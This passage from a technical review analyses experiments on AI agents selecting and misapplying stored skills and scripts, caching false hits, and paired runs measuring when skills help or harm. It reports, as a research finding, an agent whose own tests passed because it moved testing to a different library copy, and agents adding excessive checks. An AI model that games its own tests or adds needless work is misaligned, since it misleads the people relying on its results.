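The similarity of the distractors explains part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues drew theirs without regard to the task, so few closely resembled the right skill. In the largest library, about half of the runs that loaded a wrong skill involved a close match, such as "pdf-reader" in place of "pdf", and some of these may have done the job well. A company's library could contain many more similar skills, such as separate refund procedures for each country, so the low rate of wrong choices in a random library is a poor guide to the rate there. But similarity can't explain why agents stopped loading skills, since distractors that barely resembled the right skill were enough to cause it.

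How well models select skills depends on the interface. The same models, with the same libraries, recognised most of the right skills when they only had to choose, but missed most of them when they also had a task to do. The large-library test in *SkillCoach* only asked models to choose, and *SkillRouter* tested search programs, so neither could show whether an agent fails to look for a skill while working on a task.

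*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied both the size of the skill library, from 5 to 100 skills, and the type of distractors, which were random, similar or dissimilar. It tested each library in three ways: an embedding search ranked the skills, an agent chose skills without doing the task, and an agent did the task with the whole library available. The agents were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The table gives the results for libraries of 100 skills.

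| Distractors | Search: top result is right | Agent only chooses: share of chosen skills that are right | Agent does the task: share of opened skills that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.1% | 69.8% | 4.4% |
| Similar | 53.4% | 43.7% | 3.7% |
| Dissimilar | 93.2% | 77.8% | 1.7% |

Similar distractors caused much more confusion when agents chose a skill separately from doing the task, which agrees with the result in *SkillCoach*. When agents chose skills during the task, similarity made little difference because nearly every skill they opened was wrong.

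The results of Jiang, Huang and colleagues seem to contradict those of Liu and colleagues, who found that agents rarely open wrong skills. Both groups used SkillsBench, and both tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Liu and colleagues found that even with 1,000 irrelevant skills present, all the skills Gemini loaded were right, as were 82.7% of those GPT-5.4 loaded. Jiang, Huang and colleagues report 0.7% and 5.9%, respectively, with a library of 100 skills. Yet the studies roughly agree on the share of the right skills that agents opened in libraries of about 100. For these two models, it was 52% to 58% in one study and 54% to 74% in the other.

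Jiang, Huang and colleagues scored a run that opened no skill as 0% right, while Liu and colleagues left such runs out, but this explains only a small part of the difference. If agents opened at least 54% of the right skills on average, at least 54% of runs must have opened a right skill. Across all runs in any condition, an average of at most 8.1% of the skills opened were right, so the average for runs that opened a right skill was at most 8.1 / 0.54, or 15%.

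A more important difference is probably what counted as using a skill. Jiang, Huang and colleagues placed the skills in the agent's working environment and counted every skill that it inspected or invoked. An agent that opened all 100 skills to find the one it needed would score 1%, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model was probably looking through the folder rather than selecting dozens of skills to use. Agents' task completion rate also stayed between 36% and 39% as the library grew from 5 to 100 skills, so opening the extra skills had little visible effect on success.

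F1 scores also conceal the difference between missed and spurious activation. Suppose a task needs one skill. An agent that loads only that skill in half of its runs and nothing in the rest has an average F1 score of 0.5. An agent that always loads the right skill along with two wrong ones scores 2 × 1 / (3 + 1), which is also 0.5. The first agent's problem is missed activation and the second's is spurious activation, and a remedy for one could make the other worse.

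These studies imply very different rates of spurious activation. With mostly unrelated skills and a strict count, agents load a wrong skill in about 7% of runs, even from a library of 1,000. When the skills are similar, the rate is likely to be higher, but F1 scores don't show by how much. If every skill an agent opens counts as activated, nearly every run with a library of 100 includes a wrong one. This definition is too broad, because an agent may open a skill only to check whether it applies.

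Successful runs that include poor choices make worse training examples. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on successful runs, which raised its success rate from 14% to 18%. When they kept only the successful runs in which the agent had also selected and followed the right skills, the success rate reached 32%.

### Requests that no skill should serve

In most of these experiments, every task had at least one right skill. They therefore leave out tasks where the right decision is to use no skill, which make up a large share of an agent's ordinary work. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, of which 200 require a skill and 800 do not. If it misses the skill on half of the 200 and spuriously activates one on 5% of the 800, it makes 100 misses and 40 spurious activations. A benchmark built only from the 200 would detect none of the 40 spurious activations. Leaving out these tasks would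 matter even more in a test of script guards.

Zhu and colleagues included requests to which no skill applied, alongside distractors on related subjects. Most models frequently declined to choose a skill, so they were not just picking whichever looked closest. But these models only had to choose a skill, and their instructions included the option to decline, a reminder that an agent in the middle of a task does not get.

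*Skill-Use* (2026) reports a test with real tasks, in which 53 requests shared a subject with a skill but did not need its procedure. Each of six models was scored on the share of requests for which it left the skill alone. Models that were better at using relevant skills tended to score worse on this test. Most of the unnecessary activations came from requests for documents on the skill's subject. A comparable request to the shop's agent would be to draft a short article about refunds, which does not require issuing one.

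This is the most direct evidence that agents activate skills spuriously because of a shared subject, and it suggests that making agents readier to use skills could have a drawback. The evidence for a trade-off is still thin, because with only six models, a rank correlation must be stronger than about −0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Also, an agent that hardly ever opens a skill will get an excellent score for restraint.

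Newer test designs measure both spurious and missed activation. *SkillSeam* (2026) describes 100 tasks involving communications, expenses, files, health and scheduling. Some need a particular skill, some resemble a skill's description but need something else, some could fit several skills, and some fall outside the library. The software records which skills an agent reads and whether it reads several or conflicting ones, so wrong choices can be seen separately from the overall score.

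Lee and colleagues plan to test whether instructions to use skills, a common remedy for missed activation, cause spurious activation. In half of the trials for this question, the library would contain only three skills, none of which fits the task. The agent would receive no instruction about skills, a mild instruction to use them where relevant, an order to use the available skills, or an order to use a named skill that isn't there. The experiment would use Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which are more recent than the models in the other studies.

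However, the three unsuitable skills come from other areas of software engineering, so the test may miss confusion between similar skills. Each combination of task, condition, model and harness also has only ten trials. If an agent opens no wrong skill in ten trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%, since an agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making no errors. Combining the four tasks would lower that limit to about 7%.

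Lee and colleagues will also ask agents to add a feature to a web server, with or without a skill in the library for running tests or updating the code's documentation, and record whether the agents do that extra job unasked. Counting opened skills would miss any cases where an agent takes the idea from the skill's description without opening the skill.

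## Tests of procedures that run as scripts without reasoning

The experiments on skill selection mostly used text skills, which an agent can open and then ignore. Scripts run without giving the agent that chance to reconsider, and are the closest counterpart in agents to a human habit. Weber and Taneja, of the company Pheo, published detailed tests of such scripts in September 2026.

The main reason given for using scripts is consistency. In one test, four reasoning models each turned 42 questions about a database into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, three times. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the same query all three times for 26 of the questions, while the other models did so for only 11 to 13. A scripted version ran five times on each of 456 inputs and its output for a given input never varied, though it would repeat any errors just as consistently.

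### How a guard admits an input

A script's coverage predicate defines which inputs its guard should accept, and the rest go to the reasoning model. The scripts in these tests were SQL templates with blanks for parameters, such as a customer's name or a date.

The original guards looked for exact phrases, such as "more than N orders". They worked when a new question differed from the examples only in its names and numbers. But when Weber and Taneja reworded the questions, the guards accepted none of the 40 new versions, so all went to the reasoning model.

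They then replaced the phrase matching with a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read descriptions of ten templates and either chose one and filled in its parameters or declined. This guard accepted 39 of the 40 reworded questions. One of the 39 answers was wrong, an error rate of 2.6%, although with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 13%.

The error came from a question about how many "product-category support tickets" had been resolved. The guard chose the right template but entered the category as "product-category" instead of "product". The query ran normally and returned 0, when the correct answer was 19.

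Nothing in that run looked like a failure, and many safeguards respond only to visible problems. *Good to Go* (2026), for example, describes LOOP, a system that records an agent's steps and replays them without a model. LOOP won't save a procedure if the recorded result contains an error message, and it goes back to the model if the first run crashes or takes too long. Checks like these would not catch a wrong answer of 0.

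### The right script with the wrong value

To find out where errors concentrate, Weber and Taneja wrote 80 harder questions. Some fell between two similar templates, and some contained a name that was also a category or a keyword. Others asked for something that a plausible template couldn't express, or had nothing to do with the library. The guard accepted 50 of the 80, and 13 of those answers (26%) were wrong. This rate is not an estimate for ordinary use, because the questions were meant to be difficult.

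In nine of the 13 errors, the guard chose the right template but filled in the wrong value, so at most four were spurious activations. The test with reworded questions produced none. Among the questions it accepted, the guard made errors on 4% of those that fell between similar templates and 39% of those with confusing names. It declined 91% of the questions that no template should have answered.

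A guard can therefore be good at choosing a procedure and still cause harm. In the online shop, the equivalent would be a customer who wants a refund but gets one for the wrong order.

### Why the checks missed most of the errors

In Weber and Taneja's design, a new script must pass four checks before it takes over any work. The main check compares the script's actions with the reasoning version's on a set of past cases. It records which tools each version called and the kinds of arguments it used, but not their values, so the comparison needs few resources. Actions with consequences must match exactly. Other steps may differ about as much as the reasoning version's own steps differ between runs.

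This check could not have detected 11 of the 13 errors. Reading from a database changes nothing, so there were no consequential actions to compare. A query about "product-category" also leaves the same record as one about "product", so the measured difference is zero and a stricter check wouldn't help. Weber and Taneja suggest adding simple rules about values. One such rule could require that a category exist in the database.

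The check should work better on the shop's policy question, because issuing a refund and looking up a policy use different tools. But it would catch the error only if the past cases included a similar question.

The last check compares the script with the reasoning version on live requests and allows the script to be up to five percentage points worse, so a script that is wrong 2.6% of the time could pass. Live requests rarely come with a known correct answer. Running both versions on a sample of requests would show where they disagree, but nobody has measured how many errors this would catch. None of the four checks tests the guard itself.

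Weber and Taneja's devaluation test checks whether a script already in use stops once its goal has lost its value. For instance, a refund script could face a customer who has already received the money, and it would fail if it never checked the payment history. The test remains a proposal, and it would not detect a wrong parameter, because the goal would still be worth pursuing.

### A script can become unsafe when the library grows

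Weber and Taneja also varied the number of templates in the library from 5 to 30 while keeping the questions the same. The same five templates could answer all the answerable questions, and the other templates were distractors. The guard handled every answerable question correctly at every library size, 1,870 times in all.

The errors came from questions that no template could answer. The guard sent 29 of these to a template anyway, and in every case the library held at least 20 templates, including one with a closely related meaning.

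| Templates in the library | Related template present? | Questions wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | Yes | 0 of 66 |
| 20 or more | No | 0 of 154 |
| 20 or more | Yes | 18.8% (29 cases) |

The same questions came up repeatedly, so these attempts are not independent, and the rate and the figure of 20 may well differ for another guard. Still, the pattern means that a script's safety depends on the rest of the library. Suppose the shop has a script that reports when a refund will arrive, but none for exchanges. With 19 scripts in the library, the guard sends "When will my exchange arrive?" to the reasoning model. After someone adds a 20th script on an unrelated subject, the guard might start sending the question to the refund script, even though nobody has changed that script.

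Testing each script only once, before it goes into use, would miss this. Weber and Taneja therefore suggest retesting old scripts whenever the library changes, though their own design doesn't do so yet. They estimate that a guard call with 21 templates costs about $0.0015, so rerunning ten test questions for each template would cost around 30 cents. The questions would have to include some that no script should handle, since only those went wrong.

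A larger library also makes every request more expensive, because the guard reads all the descriptions each time. In a current example of the utility problem, even a template that is always right costs more than it saves if it handles less than about 1.3% to 3.2% of requests, depending on the model it replaces.

A guard's errors can also change as it learns. In a separate experiment, a guard decided whether to look up sources before answering a question. Learning from 200 past runs reduced its error rate from 38% to 24%. At first it looked up almost everything, so it never skipped a needed lookup. After training, it skipped a needed lookup on 7% of questions. That increase is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, but it appeared in all six. The guard had no way to decline, so each of its mistakes took effect.

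### Separating the choice from the details

The language-model guard chooses a template and fills in its parameters in one call. Weber and Taneja tested these two jobs separately with 76 questions and six libraries, for 456 decisions. The guard made the right choice every time, including when the right choice was to decline. All 51 of its errors were wrong parameters. Many involved dates. If a template counted orders placed before an end date, the guard entered the last day of the month instead of the first day of the next month, which left out the last day's orders.

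Choosing the template first and then filling in the parameters with a second call raised overall accuracy from 0.888 to 0.952, which cut errors from about 51 to 22. The second call cost only 43% as much as the original combined call. But the gain came entirely from better parameters, so it isn't evidence that splitting the jobs reduces spurious activation. It's also unclear why the guard made no wrong choices here but made 29 in the test with growing libraries. The questions without a matching template may not have had even a similar one in these libraries.

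Letting the system leave a parameter blank was important. When a model had to pick a customer from a list of 38 names, it sometimes replaced one real customer with another in cases where a more cautious method would have declined to choose.

An embedding search also had more trouble declining than choosing the right template. It ranked the right template first for all 53 questions that had one. But to decline 22 of the 23 questions without a matching template, it needed a cut-off so strict that it also rejected 30% of its correct choices.

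### False hits in caches

Research on caching has tested similar decisions on a much larger scale. A semantic cache stores a model's past answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough. A plan cache stores the steps the agent took, so it is closer to a library of procedures. In both, a false hit is equivalent to a spurious activation.

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) replayed about 210,000 chat questions and search queries through a semantic cache at different similarity thresholds. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026) tested ways of matching requests to stored plans. One method replaced names with placeholders, so that "Check email from Alice" would match "Check email from Bob". Another used a small classifier that made no match when its confidence was low.

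Li, Wu and Tan (2025), in *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent*, removed the parameters from requests before comparing them, so a request for a ticket from Hefei to Beijing became "Book a ticket from to". Their system then looked for a similar request of the same general kind and reused its plan with the new cities and date.

| Method | Requests served from the cache | Share of those that were wrong |
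|---|---|---|
| Xin and Abouelseoud, chat questions, similarity 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% |
| Same, similarity 0.99 | 36.1% | 7.4% |
| Xin and Abouelseoud, search queries, similarity 0.80 | 85.6% | 40.1% |
| Same, similarity 0.99 | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| Basu, names replaced with placeholders | 69.3% | 51.9% |
| Basu, 8 kinds of request, confidence 0.25 | 88.0% | 4.6% |
| Basu, 20 kinds of request, confidence 0.20 | 16.4% | 15.2% |
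| Li and colleagues, similarity 0.75 without parameters | 93.8% | 0.7% |

The error rates for the semantic cache are overstated, especially at a similarity of 0.99. The benchmarks counted an answer as wrong if the old and new questions had different labels, even when the answer would have been usable. After a blind check by one person, Xin and Abouelseoud estimated that more than 80% of these errors at similarities of 0.97 or above were usable answers. On that basis, the true error rates at 0.99 would be about 1.3% for chat questions and 1.5% for search queries. The correction is smaller at 0.80 because many of the matches there were wrong.

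Basu's figures may be too low for the opposite reason. The set with 20 kinds of request groups finding a recipe with getting directions, so using the plan for one to do the other would count as correct. The placeholder method failed because it couldn't distinguish checking email from sending it, so about half of its hits would have led to the wrong actions.

The result from Li and colleagues looks far better, but nearly all of their 2,644 requests could safely reuse an earlier plan. Their reported scores imply that only about 54 could not, and that the system wrongly reused a plan for about 17 of those, or 31%. If half of all requests had needed a new plan and the system had made errors at the same rates, about a quarter of the plans it reused would have been wrong. Removing the parameters reduced the share of missed chances to reuse a plan from 17% to 5%, but increased the number of wrongly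 reused plans from about seven to about 17.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues found that reused plans gave the same response as new ones in 93 of 100 trials. They didn't compare new plans with each other, so some of the seven differences may be ordinary variation.

A threshold that works in one system can fail in another because embedding models produce different scores and some kinds of request are easier to confuse. *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) recommended a threshold of 0.8 after finding that more than 97% of hits were correct, yet the same threshold did badly on search queries. Basu gives a similarity of 0.91 for "check email" and "send email", but only about 0.65 for two ways of asking for Nvidia's share price. No single threshold can accept the second pair and reject the first. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) makes the general point that any threshold that accepts a right match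 also accepts every wrong match that scores at least as high.

Looser matching has a drawback in plan caches too. In *Agentic Plan Caching*, Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025) had a model summarise each financial question as a keyword and reused a plan when the keywords matched.

| Keyword match | Questions served from the cache | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No cache | 0% | 91% |
| Exact | 46% | 85.5% |
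| Similarity above 0.8 | 54% | 83% |
| Similarity above 0.6 | 64% | 77% |

False hits caused only part of the loss, because a much weaker model adapted the stored plans. The models are also old, so the trend is more informative than the exact scores.

Instead of raising the threshold, a system can run a second check on doubtful matches. Xin and Abouelseoud used a small model to judge whether a cached answer suited the new question. Without special training, the model did worse on search queries than adjusting the threshold did. After training on examples from the same source, it did better than the threshold in all 18 comparisons across three datasets. But on several years of customer-support messages to Comcast, training made the check worse. The share of doubtful matches that were safe to reuse had risen from 1% in the training period to 5% later. A check like this may therefore need retesting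 when the requests change, even if the library stays the same.

A simpler rule that accepts a match only if both requests use the same verb did not help. It separates "pause my subscription" from "cancel my subscription", but not "convert audio to video" from "convert video to audio".

A cache can reliably match a model's answers and still be mostly wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache that reused an answer only when confidence was high that the model would still give the same answer. The cache served 6% to 26% of queries, but 62% to 92% of those answers were wrong, because the model was usually wrong on these questions. Weber and Taneja's main check also measures agreement with the reasoning version, so a script could pass it by reproducing the model's mistakes.

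Reuse can be unsafe even when two requests have identical wording. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (2026) gives the example of asking for a work order's status, which changes once the order is closed. A stored plan avoids this problem if it looks up the status again. But if the status determines whether the plan should run at all, the guard has to check it too.

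## Paired runs with and without a skill

Selection tests count wrong choices but do not measure the harm they cause. To measure harm, researchers use paired runs like those of Dong and colleagues, in which only the skill changes and the same automatic checker scores both results.

### What a pair of runs can show

Suppose a customer of the online shop returns a lamp and asks for store credit instead of money. The agent sends money to the customer's card when the skill "issue a refund" is installed, and gives store credit when it isn't. Only the skill differed, but language models vary from run to run, so a second pair might come out the other way. If the agent gets this request right half the time with or without the skill, about a quarter of pairs will show a success without the skill and a failure with it. It takes repeated runs to distinguish these chance results from harm caused by the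 skill.

Even when a difference repeats, we can't tell which part of the skill caused it. A skill adds text to the model's context as well as a procedure, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that *SkillsBench* had no control condition with irrelevant text of the same length. Jiang, Huang and colleagues compared skills with two simpler kinds of help on 26 command-line tasks. Agents succeeded in 50.0% of runs with no help, 47.7% with a short plan based on the task's instructions, 59.2% with a template for checking their work, and 79.2% with a skill. The benefit therefore came from more than extra procedural text. However, each skill was based on earlier attempts at the same task, so it suited that task unusually well.

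The result also depends on the checker. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, audited SkillsBench and found an earthquake task whose checker accepts a distance only within 0.01 km of the reference value. They tried three methods, and the only one that passed used a map projection that appears in the skill but not in the task's instructions. Some of the skill's apparent benefit may therefore come from revealing how the checker marks the answer. Three tasks with gaps like this accounted for 17% of the total improvement in their data.

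Some runs "without skills" still had skills. The benchmark's maintainers extracted the opening instructions from six such runs in the OpenHands harness, and in four of the runs these instructions listed 48 skills that come with OpenHands.

### Failures with plausible skills

Dong and colleagues used paired runs to collect 307 failures that they attribute to skills. In 125 the agent failed the task, and in 182 it succeeded at a much higher cost. The tasks came from earlier versions of SkillsBench (84 tasks) and the software engineering benchmark SWE-Skills-Bench (490 tasks). For each skill supplied with a task, the researchers added up to five public skills with similar names and descriptions. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenCode, could decline any skill.

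| What went wrong | Failed tasks |
|---|---|
| The agent built a required element incorrectly | 46 |
| The agent left out a required element | 36 |
| The agent spent too long on preparation or checks to finish | 4 |
| The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| The agent's software setup caused the failure | 13 |
| The skill did not apply to the task | 2 |

The first three rows make up the 86 failures in which a plausible skill led the agent to carry out the task badly. In one of them, the agent had to write a program that answers questions using passages retrieved from documents. Users had to be able to set the length of the passages, their overlap, the number retrieved and the language model's parameters. The skill's example covered only the first three settings, and the agent followed it, leaving out options for the model. The program failed because the checker tested for the missing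 option. In the comparison run, the agent included a setting for the model's name.

The skill was on the right subject, but the agent treated an incomplete example as a full list of requirements. This is interference rather than spurious activation, and a better trigger would not have prevented it.

In another case, the agent had to add a module to openpyxl, a Python library for spreadsheets. The copy in the project was too old to run. With the skill, the agent installed a newer version elsewhere and tested its module there, but the checker used the project's copy, and the module failed. In the comparison run, the agent repaired an outdated line in the project's copy. An agent's own tests can therefore pass because the agent has changed the test conditions.

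Only two failures came from inapplicable skills, partly because of the study's design. The researchers offered only skills that resembled a suitable one, and the agent could decline them. The share of such failures could be different in a library full of unrelated skills.

The 125 cases are also weak evidence of harm, because in 87 of them the comparison run used another skill rather than none. When a failure appeared in both kinds of comparison, Dong and colleagues kept the one without a skill, so in most of the 87 the agent would probably have failed without a skill too. A skill that fails where another succeeds is less useful, but it isn't necessarily harmful.

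That leaves 38 failures where the agent succeeded without a skill. Each is based on one run with the skill and one without, and the design allowed up to 3,444 such comparisons. If the agent had an even chance of success in a tenth of them, with or without the skill, chance alone would produce about 86 such failures. Dong and colleagues started with 70 and removed doubtful cases after reading the logs, so their case for causation rests mainly on those logs. The logs are persuasive when an omission matches a gap in the skill's example. They are less persuasive when the agent reports net exports as a fraction of GDP instead of a percentage, an error it could easily make without a skill.

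Among the 182 costly successes, 114 involved unnecessary steps, including 67 with excessive testing or checking. Another 46 cost more mainly because the skill added text to every call to the model. In the other 22, the agent had trouble with software the skill had led it to use. These cases are not typical. In the part of Zhang and Long's data that recorded timeouts, 23.6% of runs with skills timed out, compared with 24.1% without.

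### Losses in SkillsBench

The current SkillsBench results cover 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved. Success fell on 13 tasks. After comparing logs from tasks where success fell, Li, Liu and colleagues describe three patterns: the agent follows a heavy procedure instead of a simpler one, it follows a general recipe instead of a better approach it would have used without the skill, or the skill leads it to a tool it can't debug.

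An exam-scheduling task illustrates the second pattern. The skill recommends a mathematical model that, by Zhang and Long's count, needs 245,436 yes-or-no variables and 979,440 constraints. The benchmark's solution instead improves a schedule through repeated small changes. Runs timed out about as often with the skill (25 of 46) as without it (23 of 46), even though the skill's method looks likely to waste time.

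This task had one of the two largest losses, 7.4 percentage points. Each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so this loss means four fewer successes. Some of the other losses that Li, Liu and colleagues use to illustrate the patterns amount to one fewer success. A reader can tell from the logs that a heavy procedure hindered the agent, but not that the agent would have succeeded without it.

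Skills that agents wrote for themselves produced larger losses. Three combinations of model and harness scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with these skills than with none. In one task, a skill wrongly stated that a 3D scan used millimetres, and the agent's calculated mass was off by a factor of 1,000. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well, so whether this answer counts as a failure depends on the version of the checker. In 10 of 12 logs examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never mentioned its skills, so bad instructions can't explain those failures.

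### Losses in SWE-Skills-Bench

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software engineering. For each skill, a language model wrote ten tasks based on the skill's contents. Four combinations of model and harness attempted every task once with the skill and once without it, which gave 3,920 pairs. The prompt explicitly loaded the skill, so the agent did not have to choose it. On average, agents passed 76.6% of the checks without skills and 76.9% with them. Ninety-two skills had no detectable effect, four improved results and two made them worse.

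They assigned these labels by testing whether a skill's ten differences pointed in one direction more consistently than chance would explain. They used a 5% threshold for each skill, so if none of the 98 had any effect, up to about five would still appear helpful or harmful. The six they found are close to that number. Even if all ten differences point the same way, the p-value can't fall below 2/1,024, or about 0.002. A strict correction for 98 tests would require a value below about 0.0005, so no skill could have passed it.

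The table gives the change in the percentage of checks passed for the two skills labelled harmful and two others.

| Skill | Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | Codex, Kimi-K2.6 | Claude Code, Kimi-K2.6 | Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| asyncio-patterns (labelled harmful) | −16.3 | −18.6 | −16.1 | −16.8 | −17.0 |
| grafana-dashboards (labelled harmful) | +0.4 | −8.6 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
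| github-actions-templates | +2.2 | −0.6 | +0.6 | −22.8 | −5.1 |
| statsmodels-regression | +8.7 | −18.6 | +26.5 | −14.7 | +0.5 |

The evidence against asyncio-patterns is much stronger than the label suggests, because chance is unlikely to produce such similar losses in all four settings. A checker that rejects a valid approach from the skill could still be the cause, since all four settings used the same tasks and checkers. The evidence against grafana-dashboards is weak because most of its loss came from one setting.

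The github-actions-templates skill shows how a template can override an instruction. One task asked for four workflow files in a folder called ci. Without the skill, Haiku 4.5 put them there and passed all 16 checks. The skill contained a very similar template that used a different location, .github/workflows. With the skill loaded, the agent put the files in a subfolder of that location and failed 14 checks. The same thing happened in two more of the skill's ten tasks. In Reason's terms, the folder named in the task was a countersign that the agent overlooked while following a usually good rule.

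It is unclear how common this error is. Han, Zhang and colleagues found 118 pairs in which the run with the skill scored at least 50 points lower than the run without it. In 39 of these, the files from the run with the skill were missing or in the wrong place. But the run with the skill scored at least 50 points higher in about 122 pairs, and they don't report how many of those runs also had missing or misplaced files. Large gains and losses were almost equally common, as one would expect if most came from variation between runs.

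For the same reason, the results don't establish that a skill's effect depends on the harness. With Kimi-K2.6, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one harness and hurt in the other, but random differences around zero would also often change sign between harnesses. Repeated runs in each harness would show whether the effect depends on the harness.

### Misapplied guidance and accidental help

Jiang, Huang and colleagues compared 528 sets of three runs, one under each condition. Agents succeeded in 59.1% of runs without earlier experience, 55.9% of runs with cleaned-up records of earlier attempts, and 61.9% of runs with a skill based on the same attempts. The skill's 2.8-point advantage over no experience could be due to chance (95% interval −2.3 to 8.0). Its 6.1-point advantage over the records was more reliable. Agents with the records ran out of time more often, perhaps because the records included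 failed attempts and other distracting detail.

A language model assigned each run a main reason for its success or failure. It labelled 10.0% of the skill runs as having misapplied or ignored the skill's guidance. It also gave this label to 0.8% of the runs without a skill, which suggests a few labelling errors. The 10.0% combines following a skill wrongly with not following it, and some of these agents might have failed anyway, so it is not a rate of harm. Overall, 201 runs failed with skills and 216 failed without.

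Skills based entirely on failed attempts provide stronger evidence of harm. Jiang, Huang and colleagues tested such skills with two agents on three sets of tasks, and success was 2 to 11 points lower than without a skill in all six comparisons. If the skills made no difference, six losses out of six would happen by chance about one time in 64. Skills based on five successful attempts raised success in all six comparisons. A bad procedure can therefore do harm even on the task it was written for.

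A skill chosen by mistake may also help. When Jiang, Huang and colleagues enlarged the library, a higher proportion of the skills that agents opened were wrong, but the agents completed about as many tasks. The researchers suggest that related skills can provide useful guidance even when the benchmark doesn't list them as right. This is plausible, but the wrong skills may just have been harmless, since agents still opened more than half of the right ones. Testing this would require comparing runs with only a related skill against runs with none.

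In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to measure how much of the benefit of skills is lost when agents have to find them themselves. They will compare agents with no skills, with hand-picked skills, and with skills chosen automatically from an installed library. If an agent scored 40% without skills, 60% with hand-picked ones and 50% with automatic choice, half of the 20-point gain from hand-picked skills would be lost. They will also run every condition with and without memory of earlier successes, because notes from a past run could help in the same way as a skill.

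The study has no results yet, and its first version has only four tasks, so any average will depend heavily on those four. The gap between hand-picked and automatically chosen skills combines the effects of missed and spurious activation, although the planned logs of which skills agents load should help to separate them. Measuring the harm from spurious activation alone would require a library without a suitable skill, like the one Lee and colleagues plan to use.

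### How many losses chance alone produces

Zhang and Long reanalysed 8,769 runs from SkillsBench, grouped into 1,531 cells. Each cell contains the runs of one model and harness on one task, usually three with skills and three without. Skills appeared to help in 598 cells, hurt in 206 and make no difference in 727.

Randomly reassigning the "with" and "without" labels among the runs in each cell produced an average of 368 apparent losses by chance, compared with 206 in the real data. This doesn't prove that skills are harmless, because real benefits both reduce the losses in the real data and inflate the estimate from chance. For example, if an agent failed all three runs without a skill and passed all three with it, half of the possible reshuffles would turn that gain into a loss.

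Task difficulty also limits the number of losses. In 921 cells, the agent scored zero without skills, so it could not do worse with them. In another 210, it succeeded every time without skills, so it could not improve, and a single failure with skills would look like a loss of 33 points.

Zhang and Long then tested each task separately across all models and harnesses. Of the 83 tasks with usable data, 30 showed a significant gain and none showed a significant loss, but these tests could have detected only large losses. With three runs per condition and 18 combinations of model and harness, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 24 points on a single task, or about 28 to 39 points after correcting for testing all 83 tasks. Ten runs per condition would lower the single-task figure to about 13 points.

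The losses that Li, Liu and colleagues reported, all 7.4 points or less, are therefore too small to show which skills are harmful. Losses also vary between datasets. A task about detecting vital signs by radar lost 13.3 points in Zhang and Long's data, more than any task in the published results. One control task gained 14.3 points in one batch of runs and lost 9.7 in another. The skill files were identical in both batches, but the models and harnesses differed.

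The evidence still supports the broader claim that skills sometimes cause failures. Zhang and Long selected cells where skills had appeared to hurt, then examined a pair of runs they had left out of the selection. The average loss fell from 55.6 points to 6.9 (95% interval 0.7 to 12.9). A temporary fault that affected several runs in the same condition could explain some of the remaining loss.

The evidence of harm is strongest for asyncio-patterns and the skills based on failed attempts, because their losses recurred across several settings. The cases collected by Dong and colleagues and the misplaced workflow files show how a skill can cause a failure, but not how often skills do so. In almost all of this evidence, the skill was meant for the kind of task being run, so the harm it supports is mostly interference from relevant skills.

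These limits matter when deciding when to withhold a skill. One simple rule keeps or drops skills in each cell according to which condition scored higher. On the recorded runs, this rule appeared to raise success by 5.5 points compared with always providing skills. The apparent gain grew to 9.5 points when the labels were shuffled, which left no real effect to exploit. On runs not used to make the decision, the rule lowered success by 1.65 points.

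## Experiments with outdated and reversed procedures

In most of the paired runs, the skill suited the agent's kind of task. Other researchers started with a correct procedure, then changed the task, the tool or the goal so that the procedure was no longer correct. Some of these changes did no harm, while others made agents perform far worse than agents with no memory.

### Four mismatches that did no harm

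*Procedural Memory Under Change* (Cao, 2026) distinguishes between mismatches, errors and memory-caused errors. A mismatch exists when a step or assumption in a stored procedure doesn't suit the task, whether or not the agent follows it. An error is a wrong result, and a memory-caused error is one the agent would not have made without the procedure.

Cao's stored procedure finds the lowest total price for several types of product. The agent searches for each type, rejects items of the wrong type, notes the lowest price for each and adds these prices up. This works unless the shop discounts a combination of items. In one test, the agent had to buy one unit of almonds and one of rice crackers. The shop sold four products of each type, the two cheapest priced at $4 and $6. The only discount was $5 off for buying the two $6 products together. The stored procedure gives 4 + 4 = $8, but the discounted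 pair costs 6 + 6 − 5 = $7. Cao decided in advance to count an answer of $8 as a sign of interference. The model answered $7 every time.

The other three mismatches involved quantities, the form of the evidence and scattered evidence. In the first, the agent had to buy several units of each product, although the procedure adds up single prices. In the second, it received a complete table, although the procedure begins with a search. In the third, it had to match products' promotion groups to work out which ones qualified for a discount. Cao used two tasks for each mismatch and ran each task with the original procedure, with a paraphrase, with a version adapted to tables and with no procedure. The small open-weight model qwen3:8b never made a predicted error in these 32 runs.

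This null result rests on only 11 runs, those that combined a stored procedure with a task on which following it exactly would have produced the wrong total. Eight other runs had no procedure, and the rest used control tasks on which the procedure gave the right answer. Even if the 11 runs were independent, 11 successes would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 24%.

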